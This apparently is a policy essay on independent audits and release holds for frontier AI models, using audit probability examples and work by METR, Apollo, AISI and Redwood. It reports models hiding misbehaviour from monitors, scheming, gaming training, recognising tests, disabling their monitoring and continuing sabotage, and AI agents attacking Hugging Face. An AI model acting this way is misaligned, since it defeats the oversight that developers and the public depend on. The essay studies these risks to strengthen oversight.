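Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw. The audit catches 60 of them and misses 40. It wrongly reports the flaw in 90 of the 900 sound models and clears the other 810. The chance that a model has the flaw is therefore:

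- after a clean audit, 40 / (40 + 810), or about 4.7%;
- after an adverse audit, 60 / (60 + 90), or 40%.

The clean audit roughly halves the risk, to 4.7%. Whether that is low enough depends on the flaw. A company might accept a 4.7% chance that its model sometimes invents quotations, but it should not accept the same chance that its model would help a novice make a pathogen. To reduce the risk after a clean audit to 1%, the audit would have to catch about 92% of flawed models.

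The adverse audit quadruples the risk of a serious flaw to 40%, but the model is still more likely than not to be sound. The launch team would therefore be right that the finding is probably a false alarm, and the safety team would also be right that a 40% risk is unacceptable. If they argue about this a week before launch, the result will probably depend on who has more power in the company.

The response therefore has to be fixed before anyone sees the result. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, Britain's AISI similarly wanted to attach a set of tests to each danger threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it.

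In the example, an adverse audit could trigger a four-week hold while a second evaluator ran different tests. If the second audit was also adverse, the chance of a flaw would rise to 80%, and the developer would have to fix the model before release. If the second audit was clean, the chance would fall to about 23%, which is still more than twice the starting figure, so the second result shouldn't simply cancel the first. These figures assume that errors in the two audits are independent. If both evaluators used similar tests, one would probably miss a flaw that the other missed.

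The same problem affects repairs. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the auditing institute AVERI described a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before deciding on a release. This works well if the fix removes the flaw, but if it only teaches the model to pass the original test, the evaluator needs a new test to detect the remaining flaw.

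The developer also must not change the threshold while the evaluator is working. Anthropic's August risk report, which judges its models' risks, also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, and these updates may have made the thresholds stricter. But a hold point can't bind a company that is allowed to change what counts as failure after it receives the result.

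All these percentages are illustrative, and real ones would be hard to establish. An essay from Redwood Research gives two ways to show that an alignment test would catch a misaligned model. Researchers can check whether the model could fool the test, or they can plant bad behaviour in similar models and count how often the test finds it. If an evaluator found planted behaviour in 30 of 50 models, that would suggest a detection rate of about 60%, provided planted flaws are no easier to find than natural ones. The essay argues that current evidence of either kind is weak.

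### Models can be dangerous before anyone releases them

A hold on public release comes too late if the model has already done harm inside the company. METR argued in a January 2025 post that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing before release does not adequately manage the risk. Gomez and colleagues list three dangers: employees may misuse an unreleased model, thieves may steal it, and the model may take harmful actions on its own.

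The attack on Hugging Face supports METR's argument. OpenAI never intended to release the model that ran most of the attacking agents, so a rule covering only public releases would not have applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest, less than three weeks after METR published its evaluation of that model.

In that evaluation, METR took some comfort from Sol's open misbehaviour. OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that its monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR warned that a later model with much less visible misbehaviour could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide it. METR said a traditional pre-release test can't determine whether such a model misbehaves less or just hides it better, since that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

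Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains what evaluators could do before training ends. It is mainly about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend and hides this from the developer. A finished model can escape detection if it carefully chooses when to act on those goals and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint may still show signs of scheming. Apollo is very uncertain how often this would happen but thinks it likely enough to justify looking.

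Apollo proposes three kinds of check, the simplest of which is testing checkpoints. The evaluator can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or can question each checkpoint directly and follow up on anything odd. Apollo prefers direct questioning but thinks developers could start running fixed tests immediately.

The next step is to inspect the training data, including the exercises the model attempted and how the developer scored its answers. Auditors may find by testing a checkpoint that it sometimes games its training, but they need the data to tell whether the developer was rewarding it for doing so. To limit what an outsider sees, the developer could choose two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and share only the data used between them.

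The last is a review of the developer's own decisions. Suppose staff notice alarming thoughts in a model's chain of thought, add training examples with nicer-sounding thoughts, and repeat this ten times. Each repair may be reasonable, but together they may teach the model to hide what it is thinking. The developer would record each warning sign and how it responded, and the evaluator would read the record. Apollo expects this to reveal fewer trade secrets than inspecting the data.

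OpenAI's November agreements include parts of all three, since Apollo's team can see checkpoints, data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. But Apollo says nobody yet knows how much of this repeated correction is acceptable. An evaluator could therefore describe a worrying pattern with no agreed level at which training should stop.

A company could set hold points that require an outside check before its staff start using a new model, or before it gives the model's agents permission to change important code. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment, which an outsider could join. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes an assessment of whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm undetected. If they could, the obvious response is to remove some of their permissions until the monitoring improves. The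 company can remove them in an afternoon, and doing so needn't affect a launch.

A single check before internal use would also go out of date. AISI suggested testing again when a model passes the previous best during training, when it gains new tools, and when outside research makes its abilities easier to bring out. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse once an important assumption behind them no longer holds.

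### Objections to a binding rule

Many people who do this work think the science is too weak to support a release decision. AISI wrote in the same early account that the field was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. In newer work, AISI tested whether models would continue an act of sabotage already under way. It reported rates of 7% for Claude Mythos Preview and 3% for Opus 4.6, but warned that its methods were still in development and covered only some kinds of misbehaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

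The science of AI safety is incomplete, which is a good reason not to issue safety certificates but a much weaker reason to ignore an adverse finding. An evaluator who has watched a model switch off its monitoring 40 times already knows enough to say that this should be fixed before release. A hold point could begin with failures that the evaluator can demonstrate and repeat, while harder judgments, such as whether a model has hidden goals, would require only a written answer from the board. Some dangerous models will still get through because the science is weak, and no release rule can compensate for that.

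Developers also worry that delay rewards less careful rivals. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. A hold of 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, would take up about a quarter of that interval. Gomez and colleagues also rate model audits as the type of audit that causes the most friction with releases, because the company may have to repeat tests while the launch is on hold.

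Most releases needn't wait that long. If 15% of audits are adverse, as in the probability example, a 28-day hold after each adverse audit would delay the average release by about four days. AISI has described a system that starts with quick automated tests, where only worrying or surprising results trigger several weeks of further work. Apollo's checks could run during training and so shouldn't delay a release, although Apollo would prefer not to tie them to release schedules while evaluators are still learning how to do them.

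That reduces the burden of a hold but doesn't remove the competitive problem. If only one company accepts holds, it will sometimes lose a month to a rival. A law that covers every developer selling in a large market would largely solve this within that market, but it wouldn't slow a foreign developer that sells elsewhere or uses its models only internally. Competition may be a reason to keep holds short when a risk is small or doubtful, but it's a poor reason to launch a model with a confirmed and serious flaw, since the harm from that model would add to any harm the rival causes.

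Another objection to giving evaluators a veto is that they aren't accountable for the release decision. If METR blocked a launch, it would lose none of the revenue, and nobody elected it to decide what the public may use. An evaluator with a veto might be too cautious, or the developer might pressure it so much that it stopped looking for problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls for clear accountability for decisions based on test results, and a private veto would make it less clear who is accountable.

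An evaluator can trigger a hold on a release without deciding how the hold ends. The evaluator would report whether the model had met a condition that the developer or a regulator wrote beforehand. A named group of directors, or a public official, would then decide whether to lift the hold, and would sign the reasons for the decision. The developer could ask a second evaluator to check a disputed result. The evaluator would be responsible for the quality of its test, and the directors or official would be responsible for the release.

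A pass can also make people careless, because a customer who sees only the words "independently tested" won't know the test's limits. METR seems aware of this, since it warned readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight that they could rely on. OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, although METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

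The problem gets worse as models become better at recognising tests. If this ability cut the detection rate in the example from 60% to 30%, a clean audit would lower the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 8%. The report would look the same, and the company might still advertise it.

The evaluator can limit this by stating what it tested, how often its methods catch planted flaws, and when the result expires. A pass might read: "We found no help with novel cyberattacks in four weeks of testing. Our tests caught 30 of 50 planted flaws. This result lapses if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools." A developer would find that harder to advertise, and a hospital deciding whether to use the model would learn more from it.
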